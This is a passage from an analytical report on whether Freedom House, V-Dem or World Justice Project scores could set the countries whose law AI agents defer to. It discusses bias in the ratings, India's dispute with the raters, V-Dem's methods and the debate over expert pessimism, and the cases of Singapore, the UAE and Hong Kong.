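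Under Rule F, agents in all three countries would have begun deferring to local law in March 2026. That is easiest to defend in Fiji, where the courts had improved. In Bolivia and Malawi, the main event was an election, and most of the statutes and judges had not changed. Someone who thinks law earns respect because voters can replace the people who make it may still accept the switch to deference there, but someone who cares about honest courts would want to know what had changed in the courts.

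Many larger score changes would have had no effect under Rule F. Sri Lanka gained 5 points without changing status. Guinea-Bissau lost 8 after armed men stormed the election commission and destroyed ballots during a coup, and Tanzania lost 7 after an election in which violence against protesters killed at least 1,000 people. Neither country had been Free before its decline, so Rule F would have treated its law the same way afterward.

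### Do the ratings favour American allies?

Freedom House is based in Washington, and for decades most of its money came from the US government. Royce's *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude* puts the government's share at 38% in 1991–92 and between 85% and 94% each year from 2012–13 to 2020–21. Many of the organisation's leaders have also worked for the government. Freedom House says that the ratings receive no government funding, but critics are more concerned about the outlook of the people who produce them.

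Raymond Gastil, the social scientist who designed the ratings, produced them almost alone until 1989, with uncredited help from his wife. In *Should we trust democracy ratings*, the political scientist Sarah Bush quotes him describing the method as "hunches and intuitions". In *Political and Ideological Aspects in the Measurement of Democracy*, Giannone (2010) traced how the questions changed over time and argued that the organisation had a neoconservative bias. This argument is mainly about how Freedom House defines freedom, and it does not show whether the scores favour particular governments.

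In *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices* (2016), Nils Steiner tested whether Freedom House favoured US allies. He checked whether a country's ties with the United States predicted the differences between its Freedom House ratings and its scores on several other democracy indices. For the years before 1988, he found strong and consistent evidence that allies were more likely than other countries to score better with Freedom House than on the other indices. The evidence for the years after 1989 was weaker and less consistent. His later data mostly end in 2000, and he warns against applying the result to recent ratings.

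Bush (2017), in *The Politics of Rating Freedom*, used a statistical test, interviews and Freedom House's archives. She found that countries aligned with US foreign policy tended to score better with Freedom House than in Polity, an academic dataset on political regimes. She argues that the ratings became influential in the United States more because American officials and journalists shared the raters' ideas about democracy than because of the raters' expertise or independence.

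Royce estimated the size of the bias, which neither study had done, using 2,864 country-year observations from 1972 to 2018. He measured democracy with two parts of Polity, and American attitudes with UN General Assembly votes and arms transfers, all on scales from 0 to 100. The effect of American attitudes was about half as large as the effect of the political system itself. If two countries have identical Polity scores but one is at 33 on the attitude scale and the other at 67, his model predicts that the friendlier one will score almost 14 points higher on a 100-point version of Freedom House's rating. That equals about 0.8 on the old 1-to-7 scale, which is more than enough to separate a Free country from a Partly Free one.

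There are good reasons to treat this figure as an upper limit. Countries with a free press and independent courts often vote with the United States and buy its weapons partly because they have similar political systems. Where Polity misses a real difference in civil liberties, Royce's method may count that difference as bias. He also rejects V-Dem as a benchmark because he thinks it favours the United States too, so his result depends entirely on Polity. He finds that the effect grew after the Cold War, whereas Steiner found that it weakened. Royce works at a university in Moscow and describes Freedom House as functionally part of the US government. This hostile framing is another reason for caution, although his data and formulas can be checked.

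The evidence for bias during the Cold War is strong. A smaller bias may remain, but nobody has measured it convincingly for the ratings of the past few years. A shared Western bias would be even harder to detect, because these studies compare Freedom House with other indices. Steiner notes that his test cannot determine whether all the indices have the same slant.

Some American conservatives make the opposite complaint. The Hudson Institute's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* examined the 2018 reports on the United States, Britain, Israel, Denmark and Poland, and alleged a consistent bias against mainstream conservative parties. Opposing complaints don't prove that the ratings are fair, since a rater could favour both American allies and the liberal parties within those countries.

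Freedom House's *FAQ* responds to the charge of bias by saying that the organization vets analysts for political bias, asks them to tie each score change to real events, and compares scores across countries and years. It also says that the standards come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and that people everywhere want these rights. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that freedom is a Western preference, but a weaker one to Steiner and Bush, who accept the standards and question whether the raters apply them evenly.

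In January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid, which ended more than 80% of Freedom House's programmes and forced it to lay off much of its staff. Foundations, individuals and companies now pay for the ratings, among them the Dutch Postcode Lottery and the Charles F. Kettering Foundation. Losing government money makes the old accusation less persuasive, but it has also hurt the work, because Freedom House diverted general funds away from the ratings to cover other costs and shortened many country reports in the 2025 and 2026 editions.

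### India's dispute with the raters

In March 2021, Freedom House moved India from Free to Partly Free. It cited pressure on human rights groups, intimidation of journalists and academics, attacks on Muslims, and a sudden lockdown that left migrant workers stranded. India's political rights score stayed at 34, while its civil liberties score fell from 37 to 33. This changed its civil liberties rating from 3 to 4 and the average of its two ratings from 2.5 to 3.0. India would have stayed Free if its civil liberties score had fallen only to 35.

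A week later V-Dem, which uses a different method, reclassified India as an "electoral autocracy", a state that holds multiparty elections without the freedoms that would make them fair.

India's information ministry called the Freedom House report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced". It pointed out that parties opposed to the national government ran many of India's states after elections organised by an independent body. It said policing was mainly the states' responsibility and that the country's laws applied to everyone without discrimination. It also defended the lockdown and the legal procedure for shutting down the internet. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, accused the raters of hypocrisy and called them self-appointed custodians of the world.

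Much of the ministry's case rested on what Indian law provides. Freedom House gives more weight to what officials do in practice, so the two sides were partly assessing different things. The ministry's point about opposition victories was stronger, but the downgrade was about civil liberties, and Freedom House had already given India 34 out of 40 for political rights.

In November 2022 Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, of the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, published *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, a longer critique of Freedom House, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. They argued that the scores rest on the opinions of a few experts whom the public can't identify, and that many questions are subjective or suit some countries better than others. They found it absurd that Freedom House rated Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey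 recognises as a state, as Free, and that it gave India the same status as during the Emergency of 1975–77, when the government jailed its opponents and censored the press.

Sanyal and Arora also worried about the indices' financial effects. The indices feed into the World Bank's governance indicators, which rating agencies use to judge a country's creditworthiness. Sanyal and Arora wanted India to press the World Bank for more openness from the index makers, and Indian institutes to produce their own world rankings.

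The comparison with the Emergency is a better argument against the Partly Free label than against the scores, because the label covers a very wide range. Freedom House itself warns that countries with the same status can have quite different human rights situations. The complaint about openness also has some merit, because readers see the agreed score but not the disagreements behind it. But Sanyal and Arora offered no rival measurement, and the rater's reliance on judgement doesn't show that Indian journalists were safer than the rater believed.

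The index makers have mostly defended their methods. Freedom House cites its review process. V-Dem says it asks several experts each question, tries to recruit mostly experts who come from or live in the country, and adjusts for raters who are unusually strict or lenient. Neither has restored India's old classification, and Freedom House has since lowered India's score to 62. The score was 76 in 2005.

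Indian institutes would probably rate India more favourably. *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (Bush and Platas, 2025) used a survey of experts on Uganda and V-Dem's data, and found that experts mostly rate their own country more favourably than foreigners do. It found some support for three explanations: the two groups have different information, they understand democracy differently, and experts are biased towards their own country. The first would be a reason to trust local experts more, and the third a reason to trust them less. Replacing foreign raters with Indian ones would therefore change the score without showing which ratings were more accurate.

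### What a provider would face

If Rule F had existed in March 2021, a 4-point drop in India's score would have made AI agents across the country stop giving weight to Indian law as such. Parliament, the Supreme Court and almost every statute were the same as the month before. Freedom House still gave India high marks for its elections, so by the index's own measure, the democratic reason for respecting Indian law had hardly weakened. The provider would have had to explain why worse treatment of journalists reduced the authority of contract or building safety law.

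The Indian government would not have accepted that the provider was only following someone else's rating. It would have seen an American company that downgrades Indian law on the advice of an American organisation as forming a single group with that organisation. That weakens the case for an outside score, which is that it takes the judgement away from a small group of AI developers. India has also shown that it will confront AI companies over political judgements. In February 2024 a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini model answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. In Russia the problem would be more direct, because the authorities declared Freedom House an "undesirable organisation" in 2024, which makes it a crime to take part in its activities.

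According to Freedom House, some technology companies have cited Freedom on the Net, its separate report on internet freedom, when refusing to sell products to authoritarian governments. Each refusal is a single business decision that the company can explain and later reverse. Rule F would use ratings more broadly, applying them to every task an agent carries out for everyone in a country, including people who do not object to its laws.

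Higher stakes would also put more pressure on the raters. Portugal lobbied for a better score for the Azores as early as 1974, when little depended on the result. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, now uses the scores to help decide which countries qualify for aid. A country passes one of its indicators if its political rights score is above 17, according to MCC's *Political Rights Indicator*. If the conduct of widely used AI agents also depended on the ratings, governments would have even more reason to flatter or threaten analysts, and AI companies would have a reason to influence them too. Since corporate donations help pay for the ratings, an AI provider that used them would at least have to disclose any gift to Freedom House, and it would be better not to give at all.

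The ratings might also stop. Freedom House published Nations in Transit, a report on democracy in Central and Eastern Europe and Eurasia, from 1995 until US government funding cuts halted it. A provider that used Rule F would need a plan for a year with no new scores. Shorter country reports are a more immediate problem, because a government or newspaper that asked why an agent had changed its behaviour might find only a few lines of explanation.

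A provider could depend less on any one organisation by withdrawing deference only when two indices agree. Freedom House and V-Dem both downgraded India in the same month, which is better evidence than either downgrade alone. But if their experts follow the same news and read the same human rights reports, the second downgrade adds less evidence than it seems to.

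## V-Dem's democracy indices and the dispute over expert ratings

Unlike Freedom House, V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) publishes its experts' individual answers and a margin of error for each score. Rule V, under which an agent defers only to the law of liberal democracies, depends on V-Dem's data. The 2026 edition came out in March and covers 179 countries. Its scores describe each country as of 31 December 2025, according to V-Dem's release statement.

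### From expert answers to an estimate

V-Dem's experts answer specific questions about matters such as censorship, vote buying and whether the government obeys court rulings, rather than rating democracy as a whole. They usually answer on a scale from 0 to 4, with a written description of each step. On election violence between civilians, for example, 0 means widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, and 4 means a peaceful election.

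*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of five experts for each question in each country. The latest edition averaged 5.1 per country and topic, probably no more than the World Justice Project has for its civil liberties questions. About 85% of the experts are academics. At least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country, unless independent experts are scarce there or taking part would endanger them. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials, and it keeps the experts' names secret, partly because governments have an incentive to influence ratings that affect their standing abroad.

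V-Dem adjusts for how strict each expert is when it combines the five answers, because one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really". It estimates strictness by asking the experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Suppose a vignette describes officials who phone editors to complain about stories but never close a newspaper. Expert A gives this country a 3 for press freedom, and Expert B gives it a 2. Both then give a real country a 2. B's rating is consistent with the real country being no worse than the imaginary one, but A's suggests it is worse, since A gave the imaginary country a 3. The statistical model therefore treats A's 2 as evidence of harsher conditions than B's 2.

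Vignettes are optional, and experts who take them usually see them for about a fifth of their questions. V-Dem also gets this kind of information from about 600 experts who rate more than one country. The model also estimates how reliable each expert is and gives less weight to those whose ratings move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. This limits the effect of a careless expert, but it also reduces the influence of one who notices something the others have missed.

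The result is an estimate with a credible interval, a range that has a stated probability of containing the true value under the model. V-Dem's standard interval is 68%, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. The interval is wider when experts disagree, when few of them answer or when the model estimates that they are unreliable. To carry this uncertainty into an index, V-Dem draws 900 plausible values for each component, applies the index formula to every draw and reports the median and spread of the results.

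Coppedge and colleagues also checked whether experts' personal characteristics and opinions predicted their ratings. Only country of origin did so consistently, with domestic experts harsher than foreign ones. Bush and Platas found the opposite. The model allows for differences in strictness between groups of experts, which should reduce the effect in either direction, but because the findings conflict, a provider couldn't say with confidence whether local experts are harsher or more lenient.

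### Building the Liberal Democracy Index

The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five, which lets a strong component make up for a weak one. The first two have weights of one eighth each and the others one quarter each. The other half is the five scores multiplied together, so one weak component pulls down that whole half.

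The Liberal Democracy Index combines this electoral score, P, with a liberal component, L. The liberal component is the average of three scores, which cover equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. The formula again mixes adding and multiplying:

Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

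V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would score exactly 0.5. Raising 0.5 to the power of 1.585 gives one third, so the three terms are 0.083, 0.25 and 0.167, which add up to 0.5.

The table follows an invented country through a crackdown on the press in which nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 1.00 | 1.00 |
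| Suffrage | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean elections | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Freedom of association | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weighted average of the five | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Product of the five | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| **Electoral Democracy Index** | **0.59** | **0.50** |
| Liberal component | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Liberal Democracy Index** | **0.44** | **0.38** |

The Liberal Democracy Index falls by 0.06 when freedom of expression drops by only a fifth of its scale. It is therefore much more sensitive than the World Justice Project's overall score to the kind of change that endangers the newspaper's source.

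The formula also penalises countries that are strong in only one part. A country with good courts and weak elections (L = 0.8, P = 0.3) scores 0.30, and one with the reverse scores 0.36. A plain average would give both 0.55. The penalty makes sense if democracy needs both parts. A provider that thinks honest courts are enough to justify deference should instead use the score for judicial constraints, which V-Dem publishes separately with its own interval.

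### Four classes of regime

Rule V uses the Regimes of the World classification, which sorts countries into four classes. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018) set out its tests in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

| Class | Tests | Countries | Might belong one class higher | Might belong one class lower |
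|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | passes the tests for electoral democracy; above 3 out of 4 on access to justice for men, access to justice for women, and predictable law enforcement; liberal component above 0.8 | 31 | – | 9 |
| Electoral democracy | above 2 out of 4 on multiparty elections and on free and fair elections; Electoral Democracy Index above 0.5 | 56 | 10 | 13 |
| Electoral autocracy | above 1 out of 4 on multiparty elections for both the executive and the legislature, but fails a test for democracy | 57 | 8 | 1 |
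| Closed autocracy | 1 or lower on multiparty elections for the executive or the legislature | 35 | 3 | – |

None of these tests uses the Liberal Democracy Index, despite its name. In principle, a country could qualify as a liberal democracy with an index score of just 0.42, if its electoral score were barely above 0.5 and its liberal component barely above 0.8. Another could score 0.74 and miss the class because its liberal component was 0.79. Such lopsided cases are unlikely, but a provider that wrote "liberal democracy" into its rules would need to specify whether it meant the class or a score on the index.

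The tests for a liberal democracy are more useful in the newspaper's case than Freedom House's status, because a country with corrupt judges would probably fail on access to justice or predictable law enforcement. Rule V therefore requires evidence for both the democratic and the procedural reason to respect law.

The boundaries are as much a matter of choice as the 0.50 in Rule W. Lührmann and colleagues describe both index cut-offs as arbitrary. They added the three tests on justice and law enforcement after an earlier version had admitted countries with doubtful respect for liberal principles, including Hungary and Tunisia in 2016. Researchers can reasonably change a definition that gives implausible results, but a provider would find such a change harder to defend, because part of the appeal of an outside test is that nobody adjusts it after seeing which countries pass.

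V-Dem's Steering Committee endorses the main democracy indices but does not officially endorse the classification, leaving responsibility for the classes to the researchers who designed them. Rule V would thus give legal and political weight to a part of V-Dem's output that lacks the committee's official endorsement.

### Doubtful cases

A country counts as doubtful when the 68% interval for one of its scores crosses a boundary between classes. Macedonia's 2016 electoral score of 0.53 made it a democracy, but its interval reached down to 0.48, so Lührmann and colleagues placed it at the lower bound of electoral democracy. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there was about a 27% chance that the true value was below 0.5. Poland lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2013 because its estimate for predictable law enforcement fell below 3, although the interval still extended above 3.

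In the 2026 edition, 44 of the 179 countries might belong in a higher or lower class than the one they were given. Nord and colleagues estimate that there could be from 74 to 95 democracies, including 22 to 41 liberal democracies. Austria, France, Italy and Chile are among the nine countries classed as liberal democracies that may not qualify, while Canada, Britain, Brazil and Israel are among the ten outside that class that may belong in it.

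These results make Rule V look very strict. Only 7% of the world's people live in liberal democracies. Agents would give no weight to local law as such in Canada, Britain, Portugal, Greece, Poland or the United States, which has just lost its classification as a liberal democracy. Few people who want AI agents to follow the law would accept a test that excludes Canadian courts.

A looser version of Rule V that included electoral democracies would cover 87 countries, one fewer than Freedom House's 88 Free countries. Most countries would be on both lists. Bolivia, Fiji and Malawi, which all became Free in 2026, would pass, though V-Dem marks Fiji and Malawi as possible autocracies. Mexico would fail because V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, though V-Dem also marks it as a possible democracy.

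With V-Dem's intervals, unlike Freedom House's labels, a provider can decide in advance how to treat countries whose classification is uncertain. An agent that deferred wherever a country might be a liberal democracy would defer in 41 countries. If it required the whole interval to be above the threshold for liberal democracy, it would defer in 22. The choice depends on whether the provider worries more about helping a repressive state, which favors the shorter list, or about disregarding legitimate law, which favors the longer one.

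V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, as new experts join and the methods improve, so old scores can change. A newspaper might learn from the latest figures in March that its country had failed the test a year earlier, when the agent was still deferring to that country's law. A provider would have to commit to one edition at a time and accept that later editions may contradict it.

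### Little and Meng's challenge

Credible intervals reflect disagreement among experts, so they don't reveal an error that all the experts share. The most serious challenge to V-Dem's recent results concerns such an error.

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, pointed out that most evidence of a worldwide democratic decline depends on expert judgement. When they used facts that researchers can count or look up, such as how often governing parties lose elections, they found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They considered whether leaders had learned to weaken democracy in ways that such facts don't capture, or whether experts had become gloomier and started giving lower ratings for the same conditions. They thought gloom probably explained at least part of the gap between the two kinds of evidence. They concluded that the existing evidence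 hadn't established a global decline, though they didn't claim to have ruled one out.

They used 15 indicators and combined 12 of them, with equal weights, into an index. One was the share of adults with the right to vote. Several measured how well incumbents did, including the president's share of the vote, the governing party's share of seats, how long it had held office and whether it had lost an election. Others covered how competitive elections were and whether there were electoral violations. The last three recorded whether a country had term limits, rules of succession and rules for dismissing its leader.

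The two sides disagree less about the overall trend than it might seem. Nord and colleagues report that the average country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak of 0.41. Weighted by population, the average has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak of 0.39, largely because of declines in a few very large countries, above all India. V-Dem's own Steering Committee says that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

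But a threshold rule uses individual countries' scores, not a world average, so a provider needs to know whether a country's score fell because conditions there got worse or because the experts became stricter.

### V-Dem's reply

Ten researchers connected with V-Dem, including Knutsen and Marquardt, responded to the challenge in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They first questioned whether Little and Meng's index measured democracy at all. Among countries that scored at least 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral index, the correlation between the two indices was only 0.16, compared with 0.56 among less democratic countries.

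They found that many of the indicators barely distinguish a healthy democracy from a damaged one. On a seven-point scale of legislative competition, the five lowest scores all apply to parliaments in which the opposition has no seats. A government could harass journalists and pack the courts for years without losing the top score. Term limits are also ambiguous. Rafael Correa removed them in Ecuador so that he could stay in office, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey while he was concentrating power.

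Missing data were another problem. For 43% of the observations, each covering one country in one year, at least a quarter of the indicators were missing. The president's share of the vote was missing 64% of the time.

These criticisms weaken Little and Meng's evidence that democracy has held steady, but they don't show that V-Dem's experts have applied the same standards over time. Knutsen and colleagues therefore tested that separately.

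Between 2012 and 2022, the electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. If experts everywhere had become gloomier, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. In the countries that declined, ratings of free expression and of the treatment of civil society groups often fell, while ratings of vote buying and the capacity of election authorities rarely did. One-year changes had also become slightly more varied from country to country, whereas a shared mood would have made them more similar.

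This is good evidence against a uniform shift, but weaker evidence against a shift confined to countries with bad press abroad. An expert who reads alarming coverage of such a country might lower its ratings for free expression but not for vote buying.

V-Dem's experts can revise their old ratings, so those who had become more pessimistic might lower earlier scores that now seemed too generous. In another test, Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 editions on the 23 expert-rated indicators in the electoral index. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed any earlier score, and the changes did not tend to be downward.

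But the finding is also compatible with Little and Meng's theory. An expert who applied a stricter standard to 2022 and never revised the 2012 rating would produce the false decline they suspect. The test rules out only pessimism strong enough to make experts change their earlier ratings, and most people filling in a long questionnaire have little reason to revisit old answers.

Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter together, the statistical model probably couldn't correct for it. The model identifies strict experts by comparing them with others, so it can't detect a shift they all share. Since 2020 V-Dem has asked new experts to rate selected earlier years as well, going back to 1900 for most countries, so that they judge recent events against a longer history. This should help, but an expert could still rate 1950 accurately and last year too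 harshly.

### Are countable facts more objective?

Little and Meng called their indicators objective, and Knutsen and colleagues objected to the word. They pointed out that someone still has to decide how to count independent members of parliament, which round of an election matters and which source to trust when sources conflict. In a dataset on national elections that Little and Meng used, two people who coded the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on some questions.

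A fact that everyone records the same way can also be a poor measure. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a test that counts a country as democratic if its official name contains the word "democratic". Any two people would get the same answer, but North Korea would pass. Once governments learn which facts outsiders count, they may also avoid the abuses that would show up in the data. For example, a ruling party that used to win 95% of the vote could settle for 60% and close the newspapers instead.

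Whether a countable measure is better depends on what a provider wants to know. The number of times a governing party has lost elections is a reasonable test of whether voters can replace lawmakers, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a judge would protect the newspaper's source. No one can count judicial independence directly, and substitutes such as how often courts rule against the government are misleading where people sue only when they expect to win. A provider that wants to take courts into account will have to rely on somebody's judgement.

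Weitzel, Gerring, Pemstein and Skaaning looked for a middle way in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024). They used easily observable features of political systems to predict the scores in three leading indices, including Freedom House's, then compared the predictions with the published scores. The predicted scores declined somewhat, but later and less than in some of the original indices. Freedom House's ratings fitted the observable facts least well in recent years.

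This result partly supports Little and Meng, and is more persuasive because two of the four researchers, Gerring and Pemstein, also work on V-Dem. It doesn't establish the cause, since the predictions would miss any harm that leaves no observable trace. For a provider choosing between Rule F and a rule based on V-Dem, the result modestly favours V-Dem.

### Are V-Dem's experts unusually gloomy?

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, has surveyed others in their field about democracy since 2017. It contacts about 10,000 people and usually gets between 500 and 1,000 responses. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, used these surveys to check whether V-Dem's coders are more pessimistic than other political scientists. Most of the research team belongs to Bright Line Watch, and they acknowledge that if experts are too alarmed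 about American democracy, they may be part of the problem themselves.

In the summer of 2023, they added questions they had designed with Little and Meng. Of 544 respondents, 44 had coded for V-Dem, 16 had declined an invitation and 484 had never received one. Each respondent rated the United States and six countries drawn at random from a list of twelve, on a scale from 0 to 100. People whom V-Dem had invited rated 12 of the 13 countries higher on average than the others did, all except Turkey. People willing to code for V-Dem rated all 13 higher on average than unwilling people did. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the opposite direction to what Little and Meng's theory would suggest.

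Other comparisons gave similar results. Political scientists who often answered the survey were no more pessimistic about American democracy than those who answered once. In October 2022, American democracy's average rating was 66 among those who posted about it on Twitter at least weekly, 68 among those who used Twitter without regularly posting about it, and 65 among those who didn't use Twitter. Experts also rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the general public did, and the gap was widest in 2023.

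The comparison with the public is less reassuring than it looks, because ordinary respondents tend to rate every country toward the middle of the scale. They gave the best-rated country 59 and the worst 18, while the experts gave 84 and 2.

The main limitation, which Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge, is that political scientists as a whole may have become too pessimistic. In that case, V-Dem's coders would give ratings similar to their colleagues' and still be wrong. Few of the respondents had rated the country they code for V-Dem, and with only 60 people invited, the survey could easily miss a small difference.

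In the surveys, the experts' assessments across 30 aspects of American democracy correlated at about 0.8 with those of Democratic voters and diverged sharply from those of Republicans over the period. The experts may still be right, since one party's supporters may be closer to the truth. But a provider that relied on such experts would struggle to convince Republicans that its decision wasn't political.

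### An experiment on pessimism

The most direct test came in August 2025 with *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 334 of V-Dem's own experts, about a fifth of those active in 2024. Of those surveyed, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline over the next. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own countries.

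This link could arise because gloom about the world affects an expert's view of one country, or because an expert who has watched one country decline assumes that others are declining too. To separate these explanations, Marquardt and colleagues randomised the order of the questions. About half of the experts answered the question about the world first, which made them think about global decline before they rated their own country. The others answered it last of the three.

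Experts who had just thought about the world rated the change in democracy in their country at 0.31 on average, and the others rated it at 0.35, on a scale from 0 (declined substantially) to 1 (improved substantially). The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% range is from 0.11 lower to 0.02 higher.

The survey also asked about the quality of local restaurants, which global democracy should not affect. Experts who had first thought about global democracy rated the trend in restaurants at 0.63, against 0.71 for the others, a statistically significant difference. So the reminder of bad news made experts gloomier about something unrelated. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts resist the effect in their own field. They may be right, but the estimated effects on democracy and restaurant ratings are close enough that the true effects could be equal.

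The experiment was also mild, because nearly nine in ten of these experts already believed that democracy was declining around the world and could hardly have learned anything new from one more question about it. It shows that a brief reminder has little effect, but it does not rule out an effect from ten years of alarming headlines.

Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' opinions with changes in their V-Dem ratings between 2012 and 2023. They expressed each change on a scale where 1 is a move from the lowest possible answer to the highest. On the questions behind the Liberal Democracy Index, experts with the most positive view of the trend in their own country had rating changes 0.16 higher than those with the most negative view. For views about the world, the difference was 0.09. With advice from Little, they also chose eight vaguer questions that pessimism seemed most likely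 to affect. On these, the difference was 0.16 for views about the expert's own country and 0.12 for views about the world.

Marquardt and colleagues also simulated what would happen with different groups of experts. With the actual, mostly pessimistic mix of views about the world, the typical predicted change in a rating was −0.03. With a mix as optimistic as the actual one is pessimistic, it was +0.04. They conclude that pessimism plays a minor role at most. The figures may overstate its role, because what some experts have seen in the country they rate has probably made them pessimistic about the world.

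### What a shift in mood would do to a threshold rule

An error of 0.03 matters little to someone studying whether democracy has declined since 2012, but it matters much more under a threshold rule. If pessimism among the expert raters lowered every country's electoral score by 0.03, every country between 0.50 and 0.53 would drop below the 0.50 threshold in the same year, even though nothing in those countries had changed. If the 179 countries were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about five would fall below it. The thirteen doubtful electoral democracies, which include Nigeria, Kenya and Malaysia, would be the most exposed.

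A provider could avoid this by using ranks. If its agents deferred to the laws of the 60 highest-ranked countries, an equal drop in every score wouldn't change the list. But a real worldwide decline might not change it either, and whether a country's laws deserve respect shouldn't depend on how well other countries are run. Under ranking, a government could start jailing journalists and keep its place because others had done the same, and a country whose courts hadn't changed could lose its place because others had improved.

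Ranking countries also protects against the less likely kind of error. It cancels out a mood among raters that affects all countries equally, but this is the kind of bias that V-Dem's tests provide the strongest evidence against. Any remaining bias is probably uneven and largest for countries that have had a lot of bad publicity. Uneven bias changes a country's rank as well as its score, so it would distort rules based on either.

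A better safeguard would be to treat a fall in a country's score as a reason to look for an event that explains it. A provider could have its agents stop deferring to the country's law only if the whole credible interval fell below the line and there was also a documented change, such as a purge of judges or a new law against criticising the government. V-Dem publishes the indicators behind each fall, which makes it fairly easy to start looking. Requiring a documented change would make the rule slower to respond to gradual repression, and someone at the company would have to decide which events count.

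## Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong: strong courts without full democracy

Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong have courts that foreign businesses trust, but none is a full democracy. One party has governed Singapore since 1959. Seven hereditary rulers run the Emirates. In Hong Kong, officials have vetted every candidate for the legislature since 2021, and the general public elects only 20 of its 90 members.

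### The scores and the three rules

The overall scores below come from the World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025). The order and security scores are from the 2024 edition, as reported in the Hong Kong Police Force's *World Justice Project (WJP) Rule of Law Index (Order and Security)*. The V-Dem results come from Nord and colleagues. Freedom House gave Hong Kong 41 points in 2026. Its scores for Singapore and the Emirates are from the 2025 edition, and neither country's status has changed since.

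| | Singapore | United Arab Emirates | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Justice Project, overall | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| World Justice Project, order and security | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Freedom House, total out of 100 | 48 | 18 | 41 |
| Freedom House, civil liberties out of 60 | 29 | 13 | 32 |
| Freedom House, status | Partly Free | Not Free | Partly Free |
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0.36 | lowest fifth of countries | 0.14 |
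| V-Dem, broad class | autocracy | autocracy | autocracy |
| **Rule W** | defers | defers | defers |
| **Rule F** | does not defer | does not defer | does not defer |
| **Rule V** | does not defer | does not defer | does not defer |

The outcome for all three places therefore depends on which index is used, and none is a borderline case. Gulf Today's *UAE tops MENA region* (2025) reports that the Emirates ranked first in the Middle East and North Africa, with a slightly higher score than the year before. In the 2026 edition, Singapore rose two places to 14th of 143, according to Lum's *Singapore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026), and Hong Kong stayed 24th.

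All three pass Rule W because they do well on several factors, including honest officials and competent regulators. Fundamental rights cannot change these results, because a single factor contributes at most 0.125 to the overall score. Even if the Emirates scored zero for fundamental rights, it would still have at least 0.51 overall and pass. All three would also pass without order and security, since the other seven factors would average roughly 0.76 in Singapore, 0.69 in Hong Kong and 0.60 in the Emirates.

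Hong Kong's national security laws may be pushing two factors in opposite directions. In *法治指數香港排名前列* (2026), the government's Information Services Department credits these laws for the city's rise to seventh place for order and security, but concedes that its ranks for fundamental rights and criminal justice slipped slightly. A Hong Kong official quoted in Green Bean Media's *Two Hong Kongs in competitiveness and rule of law rankings* praised the overall score of 0.72 as world recognition, but called the fundamental rights score unfair.

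Hong Kong's average showed little of an earlier decline in constraints on government powers. HKFP's *Hong Kong falls for 3rd year on global rule of law index* (2023) reports that the city's overall rank fell only from 16th in 2020 to 23rd in 2023. Over the same period, when the security law was introduced, its rank for constraints on government powers fell from 31st to 59th, according to an extract on the website Practice Source.

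### Why the indices disagree

Bolivia is the reverse case. Freedom House raised it to Free in 2026, but the World Justice Project had ranked it 131st in 2025, with a score of 0.37. An agent following Rule F would defer to Bolivia's law and ignore Singapore's, and an agent following Rule W would do the opposite.

V-Dem's figures help explain this because they measure elections and legal restraints on government separately. Singapore scores 0.43 on the Electoral Democracy Index and 0.77 on the liberal component, which covers legal restraints. Bolivia scores 0.60 and 0.51. V-Dem's formula gives the two countries almost the same Liberal Democracy Index score, 0.36 for Singapore and 0.35 for Bolivia, because Singapore's stronger legal restraints offset its weaker elections. Singapore's liberal component is also higher than that of Greece (0.74), a democracy. V-Dem therefore largely agrees with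 the World Justice Project about Singapore's legal institutions, but the two indices differ in how much weight they give elections.

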